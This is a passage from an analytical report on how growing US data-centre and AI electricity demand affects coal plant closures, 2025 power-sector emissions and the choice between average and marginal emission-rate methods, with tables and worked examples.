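Because of these limits, the IEA left its central projection for 2030 almost unchanged despite the surge in spending. The range of plausible outcomes widens in both directions after 2030, when the shortages should ease.

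### The doubts of November 2026

A lack of money could limit data-centre construction before shortages of chips or turbines do. The IEA's projections imply $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay for from their own cash. They borrowed about $200 billion in 2025, and in 2026 the largest will spend almost all the cash their businesses generate. Construction therefore depends on investors continuing to believe that AI will be profitable. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in November 2026, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction.

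The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the elections had put 191 GW of planned US data-centre capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The result could also change which kinds of power plant data centres favour and who pays for them (Park 2026, *AI boom or doom?*).

The 191 GW should be treated as cautiously as the connection queues. Running constantly, that capacity would use about 1,670 TWh a year, more than three times what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Even the high case in Carter and colleagues' study comes to less than half of that in 2030. Developers could cancel many of these projects without changing the forecasts, because the forecasters never expected them to be built. A lasting fall in investment would matter more, since it would also stop projects that the forecasts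 include.

Industrial Info Resources, which sells data on industrial projects, said on its *IEA Report* page that it was tracking $160 billion of US data-centre projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026. Some of those starts will probably slip, but the figure doesn't suggest a collapse in construction.

### Building for demand that never arrives

A demand forecast can affect fossil-fuel use even if it turns out to be wrong, because utilities and plant owners make decisions before they know which data centres will open. A utility that wants a new gas plant in 2031 may have to order the turbine now. The owner of an old coal plant has to decide whether to replace worn parts, renew fuel contracts and keep staff, or let the plant close.

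Suppose that ten developers each ask a utility for 300 MW, and the utility correctly judges that each project has a 30% chance of going ahead. On average it will need 900 MW. But if it prepares for only 900 MW, there is a 35% chance that four or more projects go ahead and it falls short. To reduce that chance to about 5%, it has to prepare for 1,500 MW. Because blackouts are worse than idle plants, even a utility that judges the odds correctly will usually end up with more capacity than it needs.

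Real projects are also less independent than these ten. A crash in AI shares could stop all of them at once, and a breakthrough that made agents much more useful could bring most of them forward. Utilities therefore have to prepare for a wider range of demand than the example suggests. Some also profit from overestimating it, since many US regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

A coal plant whose closure a utility has postponed will still generate electricity whenever its running costs are low enough, even if the data centres never open, and so would a surplus gas plant. Customers could also end up paying for plants they don't need.

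Grid operators can reduce the guesswork by making requests more expensive. Many are asking developers for larger upfront payments and setting tighter deadlines, and some give priority to projects that are ready to connect. The operator in Alberta, Canada, temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW after requests reached 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. Deposits should remove most of the speculators, though they do less to deter a well-funded company that sincerely but wrongly expects demand for AI to keep growing.

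## Whether new demand has kept US coal and gas plants running

American coal plants are closing later than their owners planned, and in 2025 they generated more electricity than in 2024. Data centres contributed to both changes, but they weren't the only cause. Federal emergency orders covered more than half of the coal capacity that missed its closing date in 2025, and a jump in gas prices made coal plants across the country run more.

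### The closures that didn't happen

At the start of 2025, owners planned to close 8.5 GW of coal capacity that year. They closed 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, according to EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). They postponed closing another 4.8 GW to a later year and cancelled plans to close 1.1 GW. The Intermountain plant in Utah accounted for 1.8 GW of the 2.6 GW closed, and a new 1 GW gas plant on the same site replaced part of its output.

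Some of these plants stayed open because the Department of Energy ordered them to, and others because their owners chose to delay closing them. The law firm Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) explains that the department relies on Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order temporary power generation during an emergency. The table covers the coal plants that EIA names.

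| Plant due to close in 2025 | Capacity (MW) | Who kept it open | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | 1,331 | Department of Energy | Seventh order runs to 12 February 2027 |
| R.M. Schahfer units 17 and 18, Indiana | 722 | Department of Energy | Under federal order in September 2026 |
| Centralia unit 2, Washington | 670 | Department of Energy | Owner plans to convert it to gas in 2028 |
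| Craig unit 1, Colorado | 427 | Department of Energy | Under federal order in September 2026 |
| F.B. Culley unit 2, Indiana | 90 | Department of Energy | Under federal order in September 2026 |
| Brandon Shores, Maryland | about 1,250 | Owner | Closure moved to a later year |
| South Oak Creek units 7 and 8, Wisconsin | 616 | Owner | Closure moved to 2026 |
| Comanche unit 2, Colorado | 335 | Owner | State allowed it to run through 2026 |

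The federal orders account for 3.2 GW of the 5.9 GW that stayed open, and the owners' decisions account for 2.2 GW. EIA doesn't name a cause for the remaining 0.5 GW.

In *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), the Department of Energy repeats its claim to have "saved" more than 17 GW of coal power in 2025. Owners had planned to close only 8.5 GW that year, so the figure presumably includes plants with closing dates years away, many of which owners postponed without being ordered to.

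The orders are poor evidence of AI's effect. The department partly justifies them by data centres' needs, but it also wants to revive coal for its own sake and might have issued them even without data centres. The owners' decisions are better evidence, because most owners had planned to close their plants to save money.

The orders have continued through 2026. In February, EIA listed Campbell as the largest coal plant due to close that year, but the plant has missed that date too. On 20 November the Department of Energy announced an order for the mid-Atlantic region (*Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic*, 2026). Ten days later it ordered Orlando's utility to keep unit 1 of the Stanton coal plant available until the end of February 2027.

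### What owners say about their own delays

Comanche 2 shows that a plant can be kept running for several reasons. Its larger neighbour, Comanche 3, broke down in August 2025, and the owner, Xcel Energy, expected repairs to last until June 2026. Colorado's regulators decided that running Comanche 2 for an extra year would cost less than buying electricity on the market, according to S&P Global (2025). Xcel also mentioned rising demand, but it might well have needed the plant even if demand had not risen.

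The link to data centres is clearer in longer-term plans. DeSmog's *These 15 Coal Plants Would Have Retired. Then Came AI and Trump* gives the example of Dominion Energy, which supplies the Virginia counties where data centres are densest. In 2020 Dominion found that its Clover coal plant would lose money in every scenario it considered, and planned to close it by 2025. In 2023 it projected that its demand from data centres would nearly quadruple by 2038, and dropped the planned closure. It now expects to keep all its coal plants until at least 2045.

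In January 2025 Southern Company also postponed closing units at two large coal plants in Georgia, from between 2028 and 2035 to as late as 2039, and its spokespeople named data centres as a main reason. It also postponed closing a 500 MW coal unit at Plant Daniel in Mississippi, apparently because of a planned 500 MW data-centre project. Alliant Energy postponed closing its Columbia plant in Wisconsin from 2026 to 2029, a few months after telling investors that it was working to attract data centres. In *Coal was on its way out*, the news organisation Floodlight separately counted more than 30 US coal plants whose owners planned to delay closing them.

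These explanations come from the companies themselves, in statements to the regulators who decide what customers must pay for. Demand growth is a convenient reason for keeping a plant, but the long wait for gas turbines makes the explanation plausible. Steve Piper, an S&P Global analyst, calls it a "very logical response" to keep old plants until the new ones arrive. S&P Global had expected close to 18 GW of coal capacity to close in 2028, the peak year for closures, but by December 2025 it had cut that forecast to 13.7 GW.

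The demand that plant owners cite is mostly a forecast. The consulting firm Grid Strategies reported in late 2025 that utilities might be overestimating data-centre demand by as much as 40%, so some coal plants may be staying open to supply data centres that are never built.

Some closures are delayed for reasons unrelated to AI. California postponed the closure of two old gas plants, Alamitos and Huntington Beach, from 2020 to 2023 and then to 2026 because it needed them to support the grid. The first delay came well before the AI boom. A count of postponed closures therefore exaggerates the effect of data centres unless it excludes delays that would have happened anyway.

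### Illinois changes its timetable

A 2021 Illinois law requires the state's fossil-fuel plants to close on a schedule. It also tells state agencies to check whether the closures would leave the state short of power and, if so, to write a plan (Illinois Power Agency's *Resource Adequacy Study* (2025)). When the agencies published the study in December 2025, state senator Bill Cunningham, who had worked on the clean-energy legislation, said lawmakers had tried to expect the unexpected, and "the unexpected turned out to be data centers" (Capitol Fax's *State report* (2025)).

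In a draft plan released on 16 November 2026 and posted on the Illinois Power Agency's *RA Mitigation Plan* (2026) page, regulators proposed letting 11 gas- and oil-fired plants stay open for up to three more years, until 2033. Northern Illinois would run short of capacity from 2030, and the south as soon as 2027, according to the summary of the reports by Miller (2026) in *Isabel's morning briefing*. The reports attribute the rising demand mostly to data centres. Chase (2026), in *AI data centers block pollution and climate efforts in Illinois*, describes the result as fossil plants running "a little longer".

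This is stronger evidence than a utility's claim, because Illinois has committed to closing these plants and gains nothing by exaggerating a shortage. But the proposal isn't final, and the Sierra Club expects opponents to challenge it in 2027, before the state's utility regulator and in the legislature. The 11 plants may also rarely run, as is true of many peakers.

The Powerton coal plant in Pekin, Illinois, also has permission to close a year later than planned, according to *Pekin’s Powerton Generating Station now set to retire a year later* (Ponpa, 2026).

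On the same day as the Illinois plan, the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) postponed the closure of some Duke Energy coal units. It cited growing electricity demand but did not single out data centres in its press release. The same order lets Duke pursue about 3.8 GW of new gas plants between 2030 and 2033, along with up to 2.3 GW of solar and 2.7 GW of batteries. The new gas plants will probably outlast the old coal units by decades.

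### Where the extra emissions of 2025 came from

Generation is a better guide to emissions than plant closing dates. US power plants generated 119 TWh (3%) more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 and emitted 58 million tonnes more carbon dioxide, according to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026).

| Source | Change in generation, 2024 to 2025 (TWh) | Change in carbon dioxide (million tonnes) |
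|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 | +78 |
| Gas | −64 | −23 |
| Solar | +75 | 0 |
| Wind | +12 | 0 |

Gas plants as a group ran less in 2025, so the rise in emissions came mainly from coal. Coal and gas together added 55 million tonnes, and small sources and rounding account for the other 3 million.

The figures imply that each extra megawatt-hour from coal emitted 0.92 tonnes, and that each megawatt-hour lost from gas saved 0.36 tonnes. Coal's extra 85 TWh then divides into two parts:

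- 64 TWh made up for the fall in gas. Replacing gas with coal adds 0.56 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 36 million tonnes in total.
- 21 TWh was growth in fossil generation as a whole. At 0.92 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that is 19 million tonnes.

By this estimate, about two-thirds of the increase came from the switch between fuels, and the obvious reason is price. Gas at Henry Hub, the main US trading point, averaged $2.20 per million British thermal units in 2024 and $3.53 in 2025, according to the EIA. Coal plants that had been too expensive to run became cheaper to run than gas plants.

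New demand from all sources accounts for the other 19 million tonnes, so data centres can have caused only part of that. Their share depends on how much their electricity use grew.

S&P Global forecast in September 2025 that power demand from US data centres would rise by 11.3 GW during the year, or 22%, to 61.8 GW. These figures probably measure the most that the buildings could draw. They can't be average consumption, because a constant 61.8 GW would use 541 TWh a year, more than the IEA's total of 485 TWh for all the world's data centres. The growth rate is therefore more useful than the total. If American data centres use about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity, and their consumption grew by between 17% (the worldwide rate) and 22%, then they used 32 to 39 TWh more than in 2024, with a middle figure of 35 TWh.

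That is 29% of the 119 TWh increase in generation. If data centres are assigned the same share of the 19 million tonnes, they account for about 6 million tonnes, or a tenth of the year's increase.

### A different sum, and a much larger share

Another way to attribute the increase in emissions is to assume that, without the data centres' extra 35 TWh of demand, coal generation would have been lower by the same amount. At 0.92 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that would have avoided 32 million tonnes, or 58% of the increase. This share is nearly six times as large as under the previous method, for the same data centres and the same electricity use.

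The sums differ because they measure different things. Splitting the increase by fuel shows why 2025 was worse than 2024. It shares the benefit of new wind and solar plants among all the sources of new demand, so each source seems to have caused only a little fossil generation. Subtracting the growth in data centres estimates what 2025 would have looked like without it. The new solar farms would still have opened, and their electricity would have displaced coal generation.

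When each cause of the emissions increase is removed in turn, the resulting shares don't have to add up to 100%. Several causes can each have a large share, because emissions would have risen less without any one of them. Removing all 119 TWh of new demand from coal generation would have saved 109 million tonnes, twice the actual increase, and cheaper gas alone would have saved 36 million tonnes.

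The subtraction is the right kind of calculation for judging whether AI delays the phase-out, because it estimates what would have happened without the data centres. But it assumes that coal plants would have made all the cuts. Where gas is more expensive than coal, gas plants reduce output when demand falls. If gas plants had made all the cuts, removing 35 TWh would have saved only 13 million tonnes. The true saving is probably between 13 and 32 million tonnes, or 24% to 58% of the increase. The calculation also assumes that companies would have built the same wind and solar plants without the data centres, which is doubtful for the plants that technology companies paid for.

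According to the IEA, AI-focused data centres accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh of electricity demand that data centres added worldwide in 2025. If the proportion was similar in the United States, AI-focused data centres added about 25 TWh of demand there and 9 to 23 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

### Gas prices, weather and the other suspects

Gas prices are the strongest candidate for the largest single cause. The research firm Rhodium Group put the price rise at 58% and, according to Spector in *US carbon emissions rose in 2025 as coal produced more power*, attributed it to exports of liquefied natural gas and to cold weather that increased heating. EIA's figures are consistent with this, with exports rising from 12 to 15 billion cubic feet a day. Data centres may have raised the price slightly by adding to electricity demand, but power plants burned less gas in 2025,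 so their demand can't have been the main cause of the price rise.

Weather also raised demand directly. EIA attributes the extra generation to a hot summer, with record peak electricity demand, and to growth from data centres and manufacturing, but it doesn't divide the 119 TWh among them. Michael Gaffney of Rhodium told Latitude Media that the year's emissions were "part signal, part noise". He counted the fuel buildings burned in a cold winter as noise, and the way the grid met growing demand as signal. The hot summer was also noise, so some of what he calls signal would disappear in a mild year.

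Grouping cryptocurrency mining with data centres makes AI's electricity demand look larger than it is. S&P Global counts mining sites as data centres, and Rhodium lists miners alongside data centres as a reason for growth in demand. Neither gives a separate figure for mining. Electric vehicles and new factories also add to demand.

Federal policy had little effect on emissions in 2025. Rhodium found that the orders to keep coal plants open made "modest contributions". Campbell was the only coal plant on EIA's list to run under an order for more than a few weeks of the year. At its usual output under the orders, it would have generated about 3.4 TWh between June and December, or 4% of the national rise in coal generation. Had Campbell closed, other plants would have burned fuel to replace some of that. Campbell also generated less in 2025 than in 2024, so the orders had almost no effect on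 the change between the two years.

### Whether coal rose more near data centres

National totals can't separate the effect of data centres from that of higher gas prices, because data-centre demand and gas prices rose in the same year. Comparing places can help, because all US coal plants faced a similar rise in gas prices but only some are near large clusters of data centres.

The regional pattern fits both explanations. Bittle reports that nearly every state outside the West generated more electricity from coal in 2025, including states with few data centres, which points to gas. But coal generation almost doubled in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, compared with a 13% rise nationally. This suggests that data centres also contributed. Coal generation also rose in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and Rhodium found that growth in electricity demand was concentrated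 in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the Ohio Valley.

But other factors could explain this association. Virginia may have had a colder winter than other states, or its coal plants may have been closer in cost to its gas plants, so that the same price rise moved more of them up the merit order. A large percentage increase can also be a small amount of coal, because a state that burned little in 2024 can double its use by burning slightly more.

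To isolate the effect of data centres, a study would need to compare plants that differ only in their exposure to them. Researchers could check whether coal plants near a large data centre ran more after it started up than similar plants elsewhere did at the same temperature and gas price. But PJM runs its plants as one system, so a new data centre in Virginia might make a coal plant in Ohio run harder. A researcher who used Ohio as the comparison would then find too small an effect, or none.

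Without a comparison of that kind, the strongest evidence on running hours comes from models, such as the EIA analysis in which faster demand growth added 31 TWh to coal generation in 2027. The result depends on the model's assumptions about prices and plants, but demand is the only input that changes.

### Testing the reliability argument

The Department of Energy argues that its orders prevent blackouts. In August 2025, it found that the Midwest faced an emergency "due to a shortage of electric energy", a shortage of power plants and other causes. It restated the finding in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright argues that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and "likely saved lives".

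The Department of Energy's most concrete evidence comes from Florida, where Unit 1 at Stanton generated 66,230 MWh between 31 January and 6 February 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, according to *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). That is an average of 394 MW, day and night, for a week, which solar panels and most batteries couldn't have supplied.

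However, Stanton's owner had planned to shut the unit down in June 2026, four months after the storm, so it would have been running during Fern even if no one had blocked its closure. The utility did rely on emergency orders during the storm, but they can't have been what kept the unit open. The figure is good evidence that the unit is useful in a cold spell, and a fair reason to want it for the next winter, but it doesn't show that blocking closures has prevented a blackout.

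To show that, the department would need to identify an hour when the grid would have run short without the plant. For example, if the Midwest grid had 5,000 MW to spare in its worst hour of the winter, it would have managed without Campbell's 1,331 MW, but with only 1,000 MW to spare it would have run short. Neither Stanton's announcement nor Campbell's includes a figure for the worst hour.

Opponents point out that Campbell stayed open but generated less than before, which suggests that cheaper plants could usually meet demand. That doesn't show the grid can do without Campbell, because grids need peakers even though they hardly run. A better argument is that the department ordered the grid operator to use Campbell whenever its costs are low enough, so it still runs at nearly half its capacity, while Eddystone has hardly run at all. If the purpose is to have a plant ready for emergencies,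 most of Campbell's generation is unnecessary, and so are most of its emissions, which total about 5 million tonnes a year before subtracting what other plants would have emitted. The defence is that Campbell has to keep running because a coal plant takes a long time to start from cold, but that is also a reason to choose a different kind of plant for standby.

Old plants, such as the 64-year-old Campbell, can also fail. Comanche 3 was out of service for most of a year, and the country's newest coal plant, Sandy Creek in Texas, isn't due to run again until 2027.

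Customers across the Midwest pay to keep Campbell open, and the cost is in dispute. In May 2026 its owner's lawyer told a court that the net cost had been $43 million, according to Canary Media, while Michigan and other opponents estimated far more. By September the owner had reported a cost of about $259 million in its financial filings, and in November it reported spending more than $300 million (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Income from selling the plant's electricity may explain some of the gap.

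On 11 September 2026 three federal appeals judges unanimously rejected the department's legal case, at least for Campbell, ruling that there had been no emergency in the sense the law requires. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (ABC News, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The court also warned that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions and "threaten the stability of the energy market" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026). Michigan had argued that the department had never before delayed a closure unless a utility or local government asked it to (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*). The court struck down an earlier order, and the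 department issued the seventh one two months later.

The ruling concerns what counts as an emergency, and a grid can be short of power without meeting the legal definition. Illinois joined Michigan and Minnesota in suing over Campbell, then proposed postponing closures of its own. Its agencies published a study and then a draft plan years ahead of the closing dates, and opponents can contest the plan before anything changes, whereas the department stepped in at Campbell eight days before the plant was due to shut. Rising demand from data centres is a reasonable ground for keeping some old plants in reserve, and the Illinois reports justify this better than the emergency orders do.

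### Coal use is falling again

US coal use has dropped since its 2025 rebound. In its short-term forecast of 10 November 2026, EIA expects the country to burn 419 million short tons of coal in 2026, 7% less than in 2025, and a further 5% less in 2027. Power plants burned less coal than a year earlier in eight of the first ten months of 2026. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reports that the sector's carbon dioxide emissions are also on course to fall this year.

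Electricity demand kept rising, so it didn't cause the change of direction. EIA expects power plants to generate 2.7% (about 115 TWh) more in 2026 than in 2025, almost the same increase as the year before. Data centres kept growing and the summer was hot again, but gas for power plants cost 9% less in the middle of the year, and developers had added much more wind and solar. So an increase of more than 100 TWh in a year doesn't by itself raise coal generation, though it may slow the decline. EIA expects the combined output of gas, coal and nuclear plants to stay roughly flat through 2027, despite 72 GW of new solar and 20 GW of new wind over the two years.

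The forecast depends heavily on the price of gas, which EIA expects to fall by another 19% for power plants in 2027. Such predictions are often wrong. In November 2025 EIA expected Henry Hub gas to average $4.00 in 2026, but by October 2026 it expected $3.48. If gas had cost $4.00, coal plants would probably have run more. EIA also assumes that owners will retire the 13 GW of coal capacity due to close by the end of 2027, but in 2025 they closed less than a third of what they had planned. Even if EIA is right, the United States will burn slightly more coal in 2026 than it did in 2024, and its coal use won't fall below the 2024 level until 2027.

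## How much carbon dioxide the added demand causes

Growth in US data centres probably added between 13 and 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, depending on whether gas or coal plants would otherwise have run less. Estimates for a future year or a single data centre also depend on which plants would otherwise have run less. Analysts usually handle this by multiplying the electricity used by an emissions rate, in tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. There are three kinds of rate, which can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more for the same data centre.

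A data centre that draws a constant 200 MW uses 1.75 TWh a year, a little under a third of what the Campbell coal plant generates.

### The average rate

An average emissions rate is a grid's total carbon dioxide divided by its total electricity. Shi and Yan (*One number per hour is not enough*, November 2026) calculated monthly averages of 0.27 to 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour for the PJM grid in 2025. At those rates, the 200 MW data centre is responsible for 0.5 to 0.6 million tonnes a year.

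Companies use average rates in their "location-based" emissions reports. This method divides the grid's emissions among its customers in proportion to their consumption, but it doesn't measure how much lower emissions would have been without a particular data centre. Nuclear plants and wind farms lower the average, and most of them would generate just as much if the data centre had never opened.

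*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 403 very large US data centres used 68 to 99 TWh of electricity in the year to April 2025. Using average emission rates, it attributes 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to them. The emissions figure is probably too high. It implies 0.545 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but the paper also reports that fossil fuels supplied only 54% of the electricity. Each megawatt-hour from fossil fuels would then have emitted about a tonne, which is more than a typical coal plant emits, even though most of the fossil electricity came from gas, which emits less than coal. The paper's fuel mix suggests a rate of about 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a total of about 25 million tonnes.

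Their study is more useful for its assumption that data centres draw 48% to 70% of their rated capacity on average. A 200 MW data centre might therefore average 116 MW, which would cut any estimate based on a constant 200 MW by about 40%.

### The short-run marginal rate

A marginal emissions rate is the change in a grid's carbon dioxide emissions when demand rises by one unit. According to PJM's *Emissions* page, marginal emissions come from producing the last megawatt on the system. The short-run rate assumes a fixed set of power plants. On the invented four-plant grid above, the nuclear plant was already at full output and supplied none of the new data centre's electricity, so the short-run rate excludes it.

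Shi and Yan estimated this rate for PJM by modelling nearly 700 fossil-fuel units for every hour of 2025, with the cheapest available plants meeting the demand from a new data centre. Each added megawatt-hour caused an average of 0.65 tonnes of carbon dioxide in January and 0.69 in July. At those rates, the 200 MW data centre adds 1.1 to 1.2 million tonnes a year, about twice the average-rate estimate. The owner's location-based report would show about half of that, and PJM's other customers would report the rest.

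These rates may be too high. The model leaves out power lines, so any plant in PJM can supply any customer, and this puts a coal plant at the margin in 45% to 49% of hours. In PJM's published data for Ashburn, Virginia, the marginal rate was at coal's level only 21% of the time in January and 28% in July. Shi and Yan's typical rates are 0.38 tonnes for efficient gas plants, about 0.6 for older gas plants and 0.90 for coal. Combining those with PJM's published pattern gives roughly 0.5 tonnes in January and 0.56 in July, or 0.9 to 1.0 million tonnes a year for the data centre, still well above the average-rate estimate.

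The rate also depends heavily on where the data centre is. Cote and Sun (2025) simulated a year of operation on the western US grid in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*. The marginal rate averaged about 0.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour in the Pacific Northwest, where hydroelectric plants often have power to spare, and about 0.71 in Idaho, Wyoming, Colorado and Utah. The same 200 MW would add 0.16 million tonnes a year in the first region and 1.2 million in the second.

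Marginal rates have a drawback for reporting, because they don't add up to the grid's total emissions. Across the whole western grid, Cote and Sun's marginal rate was 0.67 tonnes and the average was 0.20. Applying the marginal rate to every customer would assign them 419 million tonnes, when the power plants emitted only 126 million. The total is too high because the marginal rate treats each customer's electricity as coming from the last plant to start, which could be true of any one customer but not of all of them at once.

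### Testing the marginal rate

A marginal emissions rate describes the effect of a very small change in demand. An additional 200 MW is large enough that it could use up one plant's spare output and require another, with a very different emissions rate, to start.

Cote and Sun tested how much this matters on their model, which has 1,493 points where power plants, lines or customers connect. For each of 1,000 random combinations of a point and an hour, they predicted the emissions a 200 MW data centre would add by multiplying its demand by the marginal rate at that point. Then they added the data centre to the model and recalculated the cheapest way to run the grid. Across all the trials, the total increase in the model's emissions was 114% of the prediction. Extra demand probably uses up some spare clean power first, so the later megawatts are dirtier. When they added 200 MW of clean supply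 instead, the total savings were 93% of the prediction.

An error of 14% is small compared with the gap between the average and marginal rates. But the test compares totals, so predictions that were too high in some trials offset predictions that were too low in others. Shi and Yan found that on PJM the marginal rate for a 200 MW increase was wrong by more than 10% in 24% to 37% of individual hours.

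At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, for example, the next plant in PJM's merit order was a coal unit that emitted 0.96 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and had 47.5 MW to spare. If a data centre had raised its demand by 100 MW, the other 52.5 MW would have come from a gas plant emitting 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The added demand would therefore have caused an average of 0.66 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which the coal unit's marginal rate would have overstated by 45%.

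Errors like this mostly cancel over a year, so they matter little for estimating the emissions of a data centre that runs constantly, but they matter much more to a company deciding which hours to run in. For a change of 1,000 MW, the size of the largest AI campuses, the marginal rate was off by more than 10% for most hours of every month except July.

### The long-run marginal rate

Neither study accounts for companies building new power plants because of the data centre, but the long-run marginal emission rate does. It covers how a change in demand affects both the running of the grid and the building and closing of plants and power lines, according to *Long-run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity*, a dataset from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

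Demand from a data centre that will run for decades might lead to a new power plant, while a brief rise in demand on a hot afternoon doesn't. Economists call the response of existing plants the operating margin and the response of new construction the build margin. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), which estimates data centres' effect on electricity prices, points out that studies of short, random changes in demand capture only the operating margin. Applying their results to data centres leaves out whatever gets built in response, which could be a solar farm or a gas plant.

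Nobody can observe the long-run rate of emissions per unit of added demand, so estimates come from models. Carter and colleagues' high case for data-centre growth adds 61 to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to US power-plant emissions in 2035, compared with their baseline. If US plants generate about 4,800 TWh in the baseline that year, up from roughly 4,300 TWh in 2025, the high case adds about 350 TWh of demand. The added emissions are then 0.17 to 0.42 tonnes per added megawatt-hour.

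| Rate | Tonnes per MWh | 200 MW for a year (million tonnes) | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (PJM, 2025) | 0.27–0.36 | 0.5–0.6 | The data centre's share of the grid's emissions |
| Short-run marginal (PJM, 2025) | 0.50–0.69 | 0.9–1.2 | Extra emissions while the set of power plants stays the same |
| Long-run marginal (US, 2035) | 0.17–0.42 | 0.3–0.7 | Extra emissions once companies have had time to build and close plants in response |

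The long-run range is for the whole country, so it is only a rough guide to PJM, which burns more coal than many regions.

Only the marginal rates estimate the phase-out delay, and the choice between the short-run and long-run rates depends mostly on timing. The short-run rate is more realistic until about 2030, because shortages of turbines and grid connections limit what companies can build, and the long-run rate is more realistic after that. A data centre that opens in 2027 might cause 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for four years and 0.3 for the next eleven. At those rates, a data centre drawing a constant 200 MW would add about 10 million tonnes over the fifteen years, with more than 40% of it in the first four.

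### How an optimisation model works

Most projections of US emissions come from energy-system optimisation models. The modeller divides the country into regions and the year into periods, and lists the existing power plants and power lines along with the cost of fuel and of new equipment. A computer then searches for the cheapest combination of plants to build, close and run. The combination has to meet demand in every region and period, keep some capacity in reserve and obey the law. To estimate the effect of data centres, the modeller runs the search with and without their demand and calculates the difference in emissions.

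NREL's ReEDS model divides the 48 contiguous states into 133 areas and uses 328 representative periods, according to *Cambium 2024 Scenario Descriptions and Documentation* (Gagnon, Sanchez Perez and colleagues, 2025). A separate program then checks whether the plants ReEDS chooses could prevent shortages in seven years of hourly weather. The Union of Concerned Scientists used a modified version of ReEDS for its projections, according to its *Data Center Power Play appendix* (2026).

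The searches produce the choices a single planner would make to minimise total cost, but real decisions come from hundreds of utilities, developers and regulators with different incentives. For example, a cost-minimising model would not have predicted the federal orders that keep coal plants open.

These models have also overestimated how fast companies can build. Gagnon and colleagues report that their 2022 projections showed wind and solar power expanding rapidly because of new tax credits, but long queues for grid connections, a lack of power lines and local opposition slowed the expansion. Their projections now allow only projects already in the queues to open through 2029, and they assume that very fast expansion is more expensive. These changes matter for data centres because a model that lets developers build solar farms instantly will underestimate how much coal and gas is burned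 to meet the new demand.

### Why cheap gas makes data centres look worse

Growth in data centres and cryptocurrency mining could make US power-sector emissions up to 28% higher by 2030 than they would be with no growth in data centres, according to North Carolina State University's press release *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026). Researchers at the university and four other institutions estimated this with a 26-region optimisation model. In the model, coal generation rises to meet the demand in Northern Virginia, while Texas mostly uses gas. The 28% includes emissions from cryptocurrency mining, so it overstates the effect of AI.

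The results depend heavily on the price of gas. Cheap gas lowers the power sector's emissions before the researchers add data centres, but raises the emissions that data centres cause.

An invented grid shows how both can be true. It has 1,000 MW of gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and 1,000 MW of coal plants that emit 0.9. Demand is a constant 1,000 MW until a 200 MW data centre opens. Suppose that when gas is expensive, new wind and solar farms supply half of the data centre's electricity because they are cheaper.

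| | Cheap gas | Expensive gas |
|---|---|---|
| Running before the data centre opens | Gas, 1,000 MW | Coal, 1,000 MW |
| Emissions before (tonnes per hour) | 400 | 900 |
| Supply for the data centre | Coal, 200 MW | Wind and solar, 100 MW; gas, 100 MW |
| Emissions added (tonnes per hour) | 180 | 40 |
| Total emissions (tonnes per hour) | 580 | 940 |

When gas is cheap, the gas plants are already running at full output, so the data centre's extra power comes from coal plants that would otherwise be idle. The data centre then adds more than four times as much carbon dioxide as it would if gas were expensive, even though the grid as a whole is much cleaner.

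Warming depends on total emissions, so expensive gas isn't good for the climate in this example. The emissions caused by data centres are a misleading measure of how clean a grid is, because a policy that lowered them could raise total emissions.

### Little new supply before 2030

In Carter and colleagues' model, data centres' faster growth in the high case barely changes which power plants exist in 2030, because equipment and grid connections are in short supply. Existing coal and gas plants run more and supply 55% to 85% of the extra electricity.

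US power-sector emissions in 2030 are 1,104 to 1,164 million tonnes in the baseline and 1,235 to 1,274 million in the high case, depending on fuel prices and the cost of clean technology. The extra demand of about 200 TWh adds roughly 110 to 130 million tonnes, or about 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour. That is close to the short-run marginal rate for PJM, although the two estimates come from different models and cover different areas.

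By 2035, developers have had time to build new plants in response to the added demand, and the rise in emissions depends on the costs of clean technology and fossil fuels. If clean technology gets much cheaper and fossil fuels are expensive, most new plants are solar and wind farms, and the high case raises emissions by 6%. If gas is very cheap and clean technology is not, most new plants burn gas, and emissions rise by 13%.

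Even then, emissions are 6% to 22% lower than in 2024, compared with 17% to 27% lower in the baseline, so the data centres slow the decline.

### Two projections with different starting points

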